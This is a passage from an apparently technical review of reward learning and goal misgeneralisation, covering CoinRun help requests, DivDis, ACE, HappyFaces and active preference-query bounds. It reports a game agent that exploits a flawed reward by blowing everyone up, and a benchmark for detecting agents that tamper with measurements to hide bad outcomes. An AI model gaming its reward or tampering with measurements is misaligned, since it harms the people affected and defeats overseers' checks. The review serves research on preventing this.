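They also ran a study with 12 people in the coffee scene. Each participant worked under four conditions, with the original or the rebuilt prior and with or without an explanation. Each condition had two tasks of ten queries, one with distance to the laptop neglected and one with distance to the person neglected, so each participant answered 80 queries. The prior and the explanation each significantly improved the recovered reward after ten queries, and each amplified the other's effect. Alone, they were about equally effective.

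The effects were very large. The advantage of using both over using neither was 5.8 times its standard deviation across participants. But the design removed several sources of variation. The demonstrations were simulated and identical for everyone, and the robot was given the correct sorting of the features, so the study did not test whether it could work out what a real person had neglected. The experimenters also told participants which four objectives to pursue, such as keeping the mug upright, rather than using their own preferences, and showed them good trajectories at the start of each condition. The study is good evidence that people can convey a known goal in few answers when the questions are well directed, but weaker evidence about users who are still working out what they want.

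Participants found queries that came with an explanation easier to answer, and they better understood the purpose of those queries. However, they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn or reliably rank the explained conditions higher. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, a difficulty that also appeared in the simulations.

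Merker and colleagues compared the explained queries with corrective demonstrations from 12 other people in their earlier study. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for queries and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for queries and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, they ran the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a cat. After ten queries, the arm kept the knife clear of both when it used the reward learned with the rebuilt prior. With standard active learning, it moved the knife closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. When the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed, all the methods, even random querying, did about equally well. Merker and colleagues attribute this partly to the trajectories available for queries. Many pairs differed in the direction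 of the knife, but few trajectories stayed clear of both the stove and the cat, so informative comparisons about distance were scarce.

### Asking for help during the task

Some situations that separate the candidate goals may not appear until the agent is deployed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include disambiguating levels. They suggest that other assumptions may be necessary when none of the levels available before deployment distinguish the goals, and cite the help requests studied by Trinh and colleagues as an example. In that experiment, a CoinRun agent that can ask an expert for help plays 1,000 levels with the coin away from its usual place. Trinh and colleagues plot the agent's average return against the percentage of timesteps on which it asks.

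The agent needs a rule for when to ask. Its policy gives a probability to every action, and Trinh and colleagues first tried asking whenever those probabilities showed doubt. They used five measures:

- the probability of the most likely action;
- the probability of the action the agent actually drew;
- the network's raw score for the most likely action;
- the raw score for the action drawn;
- the entropy of the whole distribution.

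They set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its top probability falls below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. Under that rule, the agent asked on very close to 20% of timesteps when the coin was moved, and the rate also matched the percentile at other thresholds. By these measures, the agent was about as confident overall with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training.

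All five measures beat playing without help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But most of the agent's requests came too late, at the far right-hand wall where the coin used to be, after it had already passed the real one. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region containing the training observations and treats anything far from its centre as unusual. The detector was barely better than the action measures when it used the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when it used the agent's internal features, and it spread the requests through the level, but the requests did not correlate with the coin's appearance. An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every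 step, did about as well as the version using internal features and significantly better than the action measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many fall early in the level, when the expert can still steer the agent towards the coin.

To find out how much better a rule could be, they trained two on the test levels, with the expert available. A real deployment wouldn't allow this, but the results provide a target. Both rules far outperformed every other method, and also outperformed the expert playing alone. The rule given the raw image queried the expert on 11.4% of timesteps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal features queried more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It had learned to query near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

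Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features probably do not represent the coin. In training, the agent could succeed just by reaching the right-hand end, so the network did not have to detect what was there. If the features do not represent the coin, no rule based on them alone can detect a misplaced one.

### When the agent is confident in the wrong goal

These results support the main objection to relying on an agent to ask, which is that an agent with a proxy goal may not be uncertain when it departs from the intended one. For example, a CoinRun agent that has learned to go right still treats going right as the best action when it is beside a misplaced coin.

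One reply is that a learner should measure how much the candidate goals' predictions conflict, not how confident a single policy is. In the worked example, each goal predicts the answer with certainty, yet the query yields a full bit of information because the predictions conflict. A learner that keeps both goals under consideration will query at the coin, while a single policy trained towards one of them won't. The rebuilt prior of Merker and colleagues shows how a learner that has become falsely confident can recover this kind of doubt. But it relies on a list of features supplied in advance, which an agent whose network no longer represents the coin lacks.

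The rule for asking could instead use raw observations of the environment. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the CoinRun experiment to 19 environments, including grid mazes, arcade games and simulated robot arms. They trained reference rules with access to the expert and the test environment. In 15 of the 19 environments, these rules did better when they received the raw observation than when they had only the agent's internal features or action scores. This agrees with the CoinRun result, but both results come from rules trained with information that an agent would not have before deployment.

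For methods that must do without this information, Danesh and colleagues also had to set a threshold for asking when the expert appears only at test time. They trained a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and had the full agent act as the expert. At test time, they used the threshold that had worked best for this pair on the training tasks. Their score also penalizes help, which Trinh and colleagues' score did not. Each step under the expert's control subtracts a fraction α of the average reward per action, so an agent that hands over every step earns about nothing at α = 1. The final score is the area under the curve of this reduced reward as α goes from 0 to 1.

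After evaluating more than 2,600 rules, they found that no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments and that asking at random was again surprisingly strong. Replacing the method for generating rules with one trained on the test environment raised performance substantially in 10 environments, while replacing the method for choosing among the rules made little difference in most. They conclude that a threshold on a single confidence or novelty score is too simple to describe when an agent needs help. These experiments are only indirect evidence about ambiguous goals. The CoinRun test levels differed from the training levels in difficulty, not in the position of the coin, so an agent there mostly needed help getting through the level.

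Confidence can also be taken out of the decision altogether. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse an agent that asks unless a mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation. At each step it does the following:

1. Work out which action its current policy would take.
2. Among past situations where it asked for this reason and the mentor chose that action, find the most similar.
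3. If even that one is too different, ask the mentor. Otherwise take the action.

The agent also occasionally asks the mentor at random and uses the answers to improve its policy. If the mentor had never chosen to run right in a situation with a coin in the middle of the level, an agent about to run past the coin would ask the mentor first, however sure it was.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that with this rule the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero as the number of steps grows. So does the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding an irreparable error and the agent's. This differs from the CoinRun experiment, where the agent did not learn from the help it received and would need it at the same rate on the thousandth level as on the first. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee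 from avoiding disaster to earning reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Over T steps, the number of requests grows no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to constants, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The total reward lost relative to the mentor grows at nearly the same rate, with an extra logarithmic factor.

The exponent is below 1, so requests become rarer over time, but for large n it is so close to 1 that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear". If requests grew as fast as the bound allows, halving their rate would take 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. They expect that starting from existing data would improve the bound a great deal, because their agent begins with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations by asking.

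The guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that the mentor is always available and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Even then, the agent is only guaranteed to do well compared with the mentor, who may be mediocre. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without some restriction on the mentor's policy, an agent whose share of requests goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfect mentor. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and lets the correct action in each be independent of all the others. The agent then learns nothing about other sections from a request in one, so if it asks too seldom, it has to guess in most of them.

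They also assume local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For any two situations x and x′, using the mentor's action for x′ in x must lower the payoff by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a fixed number. This is plausible if the description of a situation includes everything that matters. But suppose the description leaves out the coin, as the CoinRun agent's internal features seem to. Two situations that differ only in where the coin is would then have distance zero between them, even though the mentor might go right in one and turn back in the other. No value of L would satisfy the condition, and the agent would go past the coin without asking because the mentor had once gone right in what looked like the same place. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that measuring these distances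 correctly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

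## Unlabelled data first, then one question

An agent can ask a useful question only if it is considering more than one candidate goal. The robot in Merker and colleagues' experiments had candidates because its developers supplied a list of features. The CoinRun agents in Trinh and colleagues' experiment had a single policy, and they mostly asked for help too late. A learner could build the candidates itself by finding different ways to generalise from its training to situations nobody has labelled. A person would then only have to choose among them.

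If this works, one answer corrects the whole goal instead of one example. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from the British start-up Aligned AI, illustrates the idea with an image classifier. Its labelled photographs show smiling faces marked HAPPY and unsmiling faces marked SAD, so the classifier could learn to classify either the expression or the text. Suppose the face and the word conflict in 1,000 new photographs. A system that asks a person about every unfamiliar image may ask 1,000 questions. A system that has already learned both an expression classifier and a text classifier can show the person one unsmiling face marked HAPPY. If the person answers "sad", the expression classifier is the right one for all 1,000.

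Unlike the labelled photographs, the new ones show expression and text varying separately. They don't show which of the two the designers meant. An agent can therefore use unlabelled data to identify the candidate goals, but choosing between them still requires a human answer or an assumption in its place.

### How DivDis builds its candidates

Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method of this kind, DivDis. Their running example is a classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand. It could be telling the animals apart or the backgrounds. The unlabelled images include some cows in the desert. DivDis then works as follows:

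1. Build one neural network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Most of the experiments use two heads.
2. Train every head to predict the labels of the labelled images.
3. At the same time, run the unlabelled images through the network and penalise any two heads whose predictions are statistically dependent.
4. Also penalise a head if its overall proportions of "cow" and "camel" are far from those expected, so that it cannot satisfy step 3 by calling every unlabelled image a cow.
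5. Rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, and ask a person to label the top few.
6. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

Steps 2 to 4 happen together, by minimising

Σ L_label(i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ L_mix(i),

where i and j are heads and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The middle term is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the unlabelled images:

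L_MI(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

The sum runs over every pair of predictions, a from head i and b from head j. p(a, b) is how often the pair occurs, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each prediction occurs on its own. The term is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help in guessing the other's.

Lee and colleagues point out that if the heads were rewarded for disagreeing as much as possible, one could copy the other and reverse its answer on every unlabelled image. The two would then disagree completely while relying on the same feature. Mutual information is as high for perfect opposites as for perfect copies, so the penalty discourages both.

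In a simple test with points on a plane, both heads first learned much the same rule, then came to rely on different coordinates. Both of the later rules still fitted the labelled points.

### How few labels were enough

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. They removed the exceptions from the labelled images, so the background perfectly predicted the type of bird. They did the same with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using pairs of attributes such as a slightly open mouth and lipstick. The unlabelled images in both tasks still included the removed combinations.

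They compared DivDis with two other ways of using labels from the new setting, with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 labels. One was to add examples of the missing combinations of label and spurious attribute to the ordinary training set. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a classifier as usual and then retrained its last layer on a small set with all the combinations in equal numbers. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either alternative did with 128.

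The alternatives needed more labels than DivDis, even though every extra image in the first alternative was disambiguating, as was a fixed share of those in the second. They needed more because they used the labels to change what a network had learned, while DivDis used them only to choose between two classifiers it had already trained. DivDis was also much more label-efficient than the alternatives when the labelled images were drawn at random, so choosing which image to ask about accounts for only part of the reduction in labels.

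A few labels are enough to choose a good classifier only if there is one among the candidates. On the modified Waterbirds task, an ordinary classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%. Lee and colleagues also trained an ensemble of two ordinary networks, without the penalty DivDis uses to make its networks differ, and used labels to pick one. This reached 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Both networks in the ensemble had probably learned to classify the background, so labels could not have selected one that classified the bird.

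Once DivDis has picked the better head, extra labels don't improve it, because the method doesn't train on them. Fine-tuning methods, by contrast, can keep improving as labels accumulate.

The experiments use 16 labels by default, which Lee and colleagues found enough to identify the better of two heads. One label would be enough if each head had learned its goal perfectly, but real heads make mistakes. Suppose the better head is right on 80% of the images where the two disagree, and its errors are independent. With two classes, the other head is right on the remaining 20%. One label then identifies the better head 80% of the time, while 16 labels identify it more than 99% of the time, with ties broken at random.

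One label was enough on MNIST-CIFAR, where each picture joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the labelled set, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the intended goal was to classify the photograph. The heads separated digit from photograph clearly enough that labelling the image they disagreed on most identified the right head.

On this task, the person could even choose between the heads without labelling anything from the new setting. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction, on a picture from the labelled set. One head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so someone who knew that the photograph mattered could pick the right head from that picture alone. The person still makes a judgement, but about what the classifier relies on instead of an example's label.

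DivDis did worse than ordinary training on one of the four CelebA tasks. With wavy hair as the intended label and high cheekbones as the proxy, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, against 71.9% for ordinary training. It gave a small gain on a naturally occurring correlation in chest X-rays. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain, because doctors have already begun treatment, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.717 to 0.737. This measure is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Lee and colleagues had balanced the unlabelled X-rays between those with and without drains, which requires knowing which ones contain a drain.

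### Scoring methods by how little conflict they need

A learner can't discover that two goals differ if they never conflict in its unlabelled data. Aligned AI built its benchmark, HappyFaces, to measure how rare the conflicts can be before a method fails. The labelled set contains only smiling faces marked HAPPY and unsmiling faces marked SAD. The unlabelled set also contains the two conflicting combinations, and the experimenter controls their proportion, which is the disambiguating share m (the "mix rate" in the benchmark). The method has to produce both an expression classifier and a text classifier, which are tested on a validation set with equal numbers of all four combinations.

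A score of 0.75 is close to random behaviour, because half the validation images contain no conflict. A method that has learned only from the labelled set gets these right. If it guesses on the other half, it gets half of those right, for a total of 0.75. Two copies of a perfect text classifier score the same on average, with 100% for text and 50% for expression. Only a score above 0.75 is evidence that a method has separated the two features.

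Aligned AI reports two measures. The first is the lowest share of disambiguating examples at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate. Its own method reached this at 10%, with a score of 0.925, or 70% of the way from 0.75 to perfect. The second is average performance for shares from 0% to 30%, and the best result was 0.903.

These numbers measure how much conflict the unlabelled data must contain, not how many answers a person must give. In the longer term, Aligned AI aims to develop a method that can recognise the ambiguity from a single conflicting image, or even from one it has only predicted. That would matter for an agent that has to pause the first time it sees a coin in the wrong place.

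A reader of the benchmark post argued that the task is a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and match two of them to the labelled examples. It could then label the two conflicting groups "happy" and "sad" for the first classifier and swap those labels for the second. This shows how unlabelled data can supply candidate goals, but the same groups allow two more candidates, since both conflicting groups could count as happy, or neither. A designer might well want "happy" to require both a smile and the word. HappyFaces rules out these extra candidates by requiring exactly two classifiers. Without that instruction, a system would need at least two yes/no answers to choose among all four.

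### When the goals seldom conflict

DivDis works best when m is around 50%, and the reason follows from its penalty. Suppose each goal labels half the unlabelled images positive, and the two heads have learned the two goals perfectly. Their predictions still share the following mutual information:

| Disambiguating share m | Mutual information between two correct heads |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
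| 50% | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2% | 0.86 bits |

At 10%, the two correct heads receive a large penalty because the goals agree on most images. Training can reduce the penalty by making the heads disagree on images where they should agree, so neither head learns a clean version of its goal.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) finds that methods of this kind, including DivDis and D-BAT, are highly sensitive to the make-up of the unlabelled data. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces D-BAT for the same problem as DivDis, in which a proxy matches the label perfectly. D-BAT rewards outright disagreement, so it suits data in which the goals conflict on every image.

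Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to avoid the problem by making heads disagree on only some of the images. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, where concept extrapolation means extending a concept learned in a narrow setting correctly to new ones. The user supplies a lower bound on the disambiguating share. With 1,000 unlabelled images, a bound of 10% and two heads, a training round would go roughly like this:

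1. Find the 50 images on which head A is most likely to answer "no" and head B "yes".
2. Find the 50 on which the opposite is most likely.
3. Train the heads to give those conflicting answers more confidently, while still fitting the labelled images.
4. Update the selection as the heads change, and repeat.

The other 900 images add nothing to the disagreement part of the loss, so the heads can agree on them. In practice, the bound starts at zero and rises during training, and selection happens within each small batch of images.

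Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text tasks at disambiguating shares of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true share was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the share rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at shares of 50% and above and poorly below that. When the true share is 10%, for example, a bound of 50% forces the heads to disagree on at least 40% of the images without reason. DivDis performed best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as expected from their penalties.

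ACE therefore needs less conflict in the data, but someone has to estimate how much there is. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out images gets noticeably worse. The signal was very strong on synthetic images and moderate on more realistic ones, though they used the true shares to choose the cut-off.

We can also learn little from the comparison about how many labels a person would have to give, because Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match each head to its goal. This measured only whether the right candidate existed. They also acknowledge that disagreement alone may produce the wrong candidates. Two heads can differ over some unrelated feature and still fit all the labelled data, and a person would then be choosing between two wrong goals.

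In another experiment, on detecting tampering with measurements, background knowledge replaced the human answer. A classifier learns to judge whether an outcome is good from cases where the measurements are reliable, then has to judge cases where an agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The two candidate classifiers detect "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good". The benchmark's agents never tamper when the outcome is good, so wherever the two classifiers disagree, the intended one is the one that outputs "bad", and no label is needed to identify it.

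About 10% of the apparent successes in the unreliable data were fake. On one of the two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised detector at separating real successes from fakes. On the other, it was further behind but still well ahead of the simpler baselines. ACE did not use the untrusted measurements, which the specialised detector relied on. It also needed no human answers, but only because the researchers knew which way the two goals could diverge.

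### One choice in CoinRun

The ACE agent of Armstrong and colleagues applied the approach to an agent that acts. It had learned from ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and its designers wanted it to pursue the coin in levels where the position was random. The procedure was:

1. Use the original levels to learn which situations bring reward and which do not. Each example consists of the last two images of the game, because one image does not show how the character is moving, plus a bar whose shade of grey encodes the action.
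2. Let the agent explore 50 of the altered levels, moving mainly right, and save the images from its first 50 timesteps in each. It receives no reward information.
3. Run ACE on the old and new images to produce two reward functions, R₀ and R₁. R₀ turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and R₁ getting the coin.
4. Show a person one image that scores highly under each, and ask which represents success.
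5. Train the agent for another 100,000 timesteps in the altered levels, with R₁ computing its reward.

The extra training was short compared with the 200 million timesteps the standard agent had received. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent, which skipped the question in step 4 and maximised the average of R₀ and R₁. They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

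| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Human choices after initial training |
|---|---|---|
| Move-right baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 0 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 0 |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 1 |

The prudent agent scored 6.29 points higher than the standard agent, and the human choice added another 6.28, so about half the improvement came before anyone answered a question. Averaging the rewards works reasonably well in CoinRun because the goals are compatible: an agent can collect the coin and then run to the end. Averaging would be a poor substitute for an answer if pursuing one goal ruled out the other.

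The agent's behaviour also changed in the right way. In a level where the standard agent jumped endlessly against the far wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from a group of monsters. The ACE agent went straight to a coin beside them, because getting the coin ends the level.

Trinh and colleagues suspected that their agent's internal features did not represent the coin. These results suggest a way around that problem. ACE learns its candidate rewards from images rather than from the agent's policy, so one of the candidates can still depend on the coin even if the policy ignores it. But the new images must show coins in unusual places, so someone has to provide levels that have them.

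The evidence is thin, however. Armstrong and colleagues tested one game and give a single score for each agent, without showing how much scores vary between training runs. That variation might explain a gap of six points, though chance in the choice of levels can't, because there were 50,000 test levels. They also don't report how often an agent trained with the true reward on the altered levels would get the coin, so it is hard to tell whether the ACE agent missed 28% of coins because its learned reward was imperfect or because the levels were difficult.

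Outsiders could not easily check the result either, because the 2023 paper describes ACE as proprietary and does not explain how it produces the two rewards. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that a patent was pending. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 examples. He said the company aimed to need none, so that a system would find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. Daniels and colleagues published a version of ACE two years later, which lets outsiders examine the general method. But that paper covers only image and text classifiers, and four of its authors also worked on the CoinRun paper. No independent replication of the CoinRun result appears to have been published.

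### Correcting a reward without asking

Armstrong and colleagues expected the agent to eventually be able to choose the right reward itself. Armstrong has since built a small example in which an agent does so, as part of his work on value generalisation, his name for concept extrapolation when the concept is a value. The example is a game called Humans, in which people enter from the left and must leave on the right before they expire. The player can make the leading person drill through an obstacle or explode. An explosion clears obstacles but kills that person and anyone nearby. A yellow bar grows each time someone escapes, and a large yellow frowning face appears after an explosion.

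The agent learned a reward from human play, using the ten frames before and after each rescue. This reward mostly detected yellow spreading across the score bar. The frowning face covered the bar in yellow, so it scored even higher than a rescue, and the agent learned to blow everyone up.

The agent then compared the scenes that scored highly under its learned reward with the rewarded scenes in the human games. A classifier separated the two sets almost immediately, but took longer to tell one group of levels from another. The agent treated this as a sign that its reward might be wrong and retrained it with the suspicious scenes marked as unrewarding. A policy trained on the new reward saved nearly everyone. The scenes that scored highly under the new reward were hard to distinguish from those in the human games, so the agent had a reason to prefer the new reward.

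| Stage | Human input |
|---|---|
| Learning the first reward | Several complete games, with every rescue marked |
| Learning to exploit that reward | None |
| Detecting a possible error | None, though the agent could ask here whether explosions count as success |
| Learning a corrected reward | None |
| Choosing a cautious policy | None during the run, but a designer picks the rule for combining the two rewards |

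In the last row, the two rewards conflict. Maximising whichever reward was lower gave nearly optimal behaviour. Averaging the two equally, after putting them on the same scale, gave unstable results, and giving the faulty reward twice the weight was disastrous. So the averaging that helped the prudent agent in CoinRun was unsafe here.

The agent avoided asking a question by assuming that a correct reward leads to familiar scenes. That happened to be true in Humans, where people could still walk off the right of the screen as they had in the demonstrations. The assumption would not settle the choice in CoinRun, where the rewarded images showed the coin next to the end wall. In the altered levels, a wall without a coin and a coin without a wall are both unfamiliar, so familiarity gives no clear reason to prefer either goal, and a person would still have to choose.

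Another programmer who informally reran the game also found that the corrected reward had not captured the idea of a rescue. The reward for frames in which only the bar moved was 0.597, compared with 0.578 before the correction, and a rescue in which the bar stayed still received almost no reward. Marking explosions as unrewarding had removed one way to exploit the reward, but it had not separated rescues from the movement of the bar, because the two always occur together in ordinary games. The programmer then edited rescue frames so that the bar did not move and labelled them as successes. As few as 40 of these frames raised the score for a rescue without the bar moving and cut the score for the bar moving alone from 0.516 to 0.191. This fix required labelled examples that separated the two events, made by someone who already knew that the reward did not distinguish them.

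Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, still lists academically rigorous solutions to value generalisation among the planned outputs of his research.

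## Whether chosen queries need fewer answers than random ones

With two candidate goals, perfect answers and a disambiguating share m of 2%, one well-chosen query should replace 50 random labels on average. Measured savings are usually much smaller, ranging from a fivefold reduction to no reduction, and in some experiments chosen queries did worse than random ones. Even in DivDis, choosing which images to label explained only part of the low label count.

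Some of this spread arises because useful questions are rarer in some problems than in others. The way experimenters test a learner also matters, and can change the number of answers a single method needs about eightfold.

### A label bound that depends on the problem

Most guarantees for active preference learning cover the worst case, so they give the same number of labels for easy and hard sets of comparisons with equally many features. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, derive a bound that depends on how hard the comparisons are. Their learner has a fixed pool of pairs and must work out which member of each pair people prefer.

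For a pair (A, B), let z = φ(A) − φ(B), so that w·z is the true difference in reward. If w·z is large, a rough estimate is enough to tell which is better. If it is close to zero, the learner needs a precise one. Let λ be the share of questions spent on each pair, and let V(z, λ) be the variance of the estimated reward difference for z, per question asked. After n questions, the standard error is about √(V/n), and the learner can trust the sign of its estimate once this is well below |w·z|. That takes on the order of V/(w·z)² questions. The hardest pair determines the total, so the best allocation of questions gives

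ρ = min over λ of [ max over z of V(z, λ) / (w·z)² ].

Zhao and Jun give an algorithm whose label count is proportional to ρ, apart from logarithmic factors and some additional terms, including the labels used in a warm-up phase. They also prove that any method with the same guarantee needs at least a constant times ρ labels. The constant is smaller when some answers are nearly certain, which widens the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

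Chosen queries can save labels by skipping pairs that are already settled. Suppose there are d pairs, each revealing a different weight, and the reward difference is 1 in all but one pair, where it is a small number ε. Querying every pair equally often takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because the easy pairs are queried until the hard one is settled. Dropping each pair once it is settled takes about d + 1/ε². With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 labels against 110. Zhao and Jun compare their method here with a standard design that reduces the largest uncertainty, not with random sampling, which would also spread its queries about evenly over these pairs. The saving can't exceed a factor of d, and it shrinks as the hard pair gets easier.

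Their practical rule works in the same way. For each pair, the learner computes a confidence interval for the reward difference and asks about the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|.

If the interval runs from 0.2 to 2, the learner is very unsure of the size of the difference but already knows its sign, so the value is negative and the learner doesn't need to ask. An interval from −0.3 to 0.3 is much narrower but doesn't show which option is preferred.

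The rule needs both terms. Zhao and Jun also tested plain uncertainty sampling, which queries the pair with the smallest estimated difference, on 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. The 40 hardest pairs all depended on the same direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated its queries on these pairs, gained little information about the rest, and settled significantly fewer pairs than any other method, including random sampling.

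### Counting queries with simulated users

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, report one of the clearest recent counts of the queries needed to reach a threshold. They focus on assistive devices such as exoskeletons, whose designers often don't know which outcomes a user values. The user tries a control setting, sensors measure outcomes such as energy use, and the user says whether the new setting was better than the previous one. They allow two minutes per query. All their users so far are simulated.

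The learner uses a forward model to predict the outcomes of a control setting and a reward model to estimate how much the user values those outcomes. Both models affect the choice of question, because the learner can choose only a setting, not its outcomes. A comparison that would be very informative is no use if the device doesn't produce the predicted outcomes.

Park and Collins compared three ways of choosing settings. One was random. Another, mutual-information querying, maximised the information gain about the reward, using the forward model's predicted outcomes. The third was their own method, boundary lookahead, which works as follows:

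1. Collect a target set of settings that would make informative comparisons with the current one, and whose outcomes the forward model could still learn to predict better.
2. For a candidate setting, predict the outcomes and the user's answer.
3. Update both models as if the prediction had come true.
4. Calculate how much the average information gain still available from the target set would fall.
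5. Try the candidate with the largest expected fall.

A large fall means the answer would also resolve comparisons the user has not made. Ordinary information gain, by contrast, scores a query only by its own answer.

A simulation of 30 users had eight control parameters and eight outcomes, with noise added to the settings, the measurements and the answers. The threshold was a 10% error rate in predicting which of two outcomes a user preferred.

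| Querying rule | Queries to 10% error | Relative to random | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 1.00 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 0.59 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 0.43 | 13.8 hours |

Boundary lookahead saved 545 queries, or about 18 hours of a user's time. That is substantial, but it is a factor of 2.3 rather than 50, and the nearly 14 hours of testing that remain are still a lot to ask.

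Mutual-information querying was less dependable. It helped with few outcomes, but its advantage disappeared as Park and Collins added more, and in the highest dimension tested it needed more queries than random. Their explanation is that a learner with little data in a large space can extrapolate in many ways, and those extrapolations conflict most in regions it knows least about. A rule that looks for conflict is drawn to these regions, even if they have little to do with the comparisons the learner will later have to make. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage throughout the range tested. (Where a simulated user had not reached the threshold after 1,000 queries, Park and Collins extrapolated from a fitted curve, so the counts for the hardest conditions are rougher.)

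No choice of questions could compensate for an unsuitable reward model. When a linear model replaced the flexible one, the error levelled off above 10%, so it could not reach the threshold. Leaving out an outcome the user cared about also raised the error sharply, while including irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm.

A lower query count did not always lead to better behaviour, either. After 1,000 queries, Park and Collins used the learned models to choose a final control setting. With no restrictions on the settings, boundary lookahead did about as well as mutual information. It did best when they reused the models under 210 different sets of restrictions, which required the learner to know about more than one good setting.

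### Why the test pairs change the count

The figure of 413 applies to a test set with equal numbers of pairs from four ranges of difficulty. Park and Collins scaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and sorted pairs into these ranges by the true gap in reward: 0.02 to 0.04, 0.04 to 0.08, 0.08 to 0.16, and above 0.16. When they tested boundary lookahead only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.08, it reached 10% error after about 50 queries.

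Part of the difference arises because the threshold is an average. A learner that makes no mistakes on the two wider ranges still has to get its error rate on the two narrower ones down to 20% to pass on the balanced set. Narrower gaps require more precise estimates, and the error of an estimate usually shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Resolving a gap half as wide therefore takes about four times as many answers, and resolving a gap of 0.02 takes about 16 times as many as a gap of 0.08. The same squared dependence appears as (w·z)² in Zhao and Jun's bound.

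Users also make more mistakes when the two options are close. With the noise in these simulations, a user picks the wrong option 24% of the time at a gap of 0.02, 7.9% at 0.04 and 0.23% at 0.08.

The test set can affect the ranking of methods as well as the number of answers they need. Boundary lookahead had its largest relative advantage on small gaps. Mutual-information querying saved 41% of the answers on the balanced set but did worse than random querying on the easiest pairs. Testing only on easy pairs could therefore lead an experimenter to conclude that choosing queries by information gain is harmful.

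For an ambiguous goal, the easier test is probably the more relevant one. In CoinRun, only the coin earns reward, so the comparison that separates "get the coin" from "go right" has the widest reward gap the game allows. A designer who wants to know which of these goals the agent has learned doesn't need the agent to rank two nearly identical routes to the coin. But the simulated learner started with no list of candidate goals and had to learn a whole reward function, so its 50 queries are not an estimate for CoinRun.

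### Simulated answers and human ones

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) ran random and active versions of five methods on the same 12 tasks, including simulated walking robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each method trained a neural network to predict which of two short trajectories an annotator would prefer. It started with 8 answers, then received 60 more, to queries from a pool of 150,000. The active versions chose queries by information gain.

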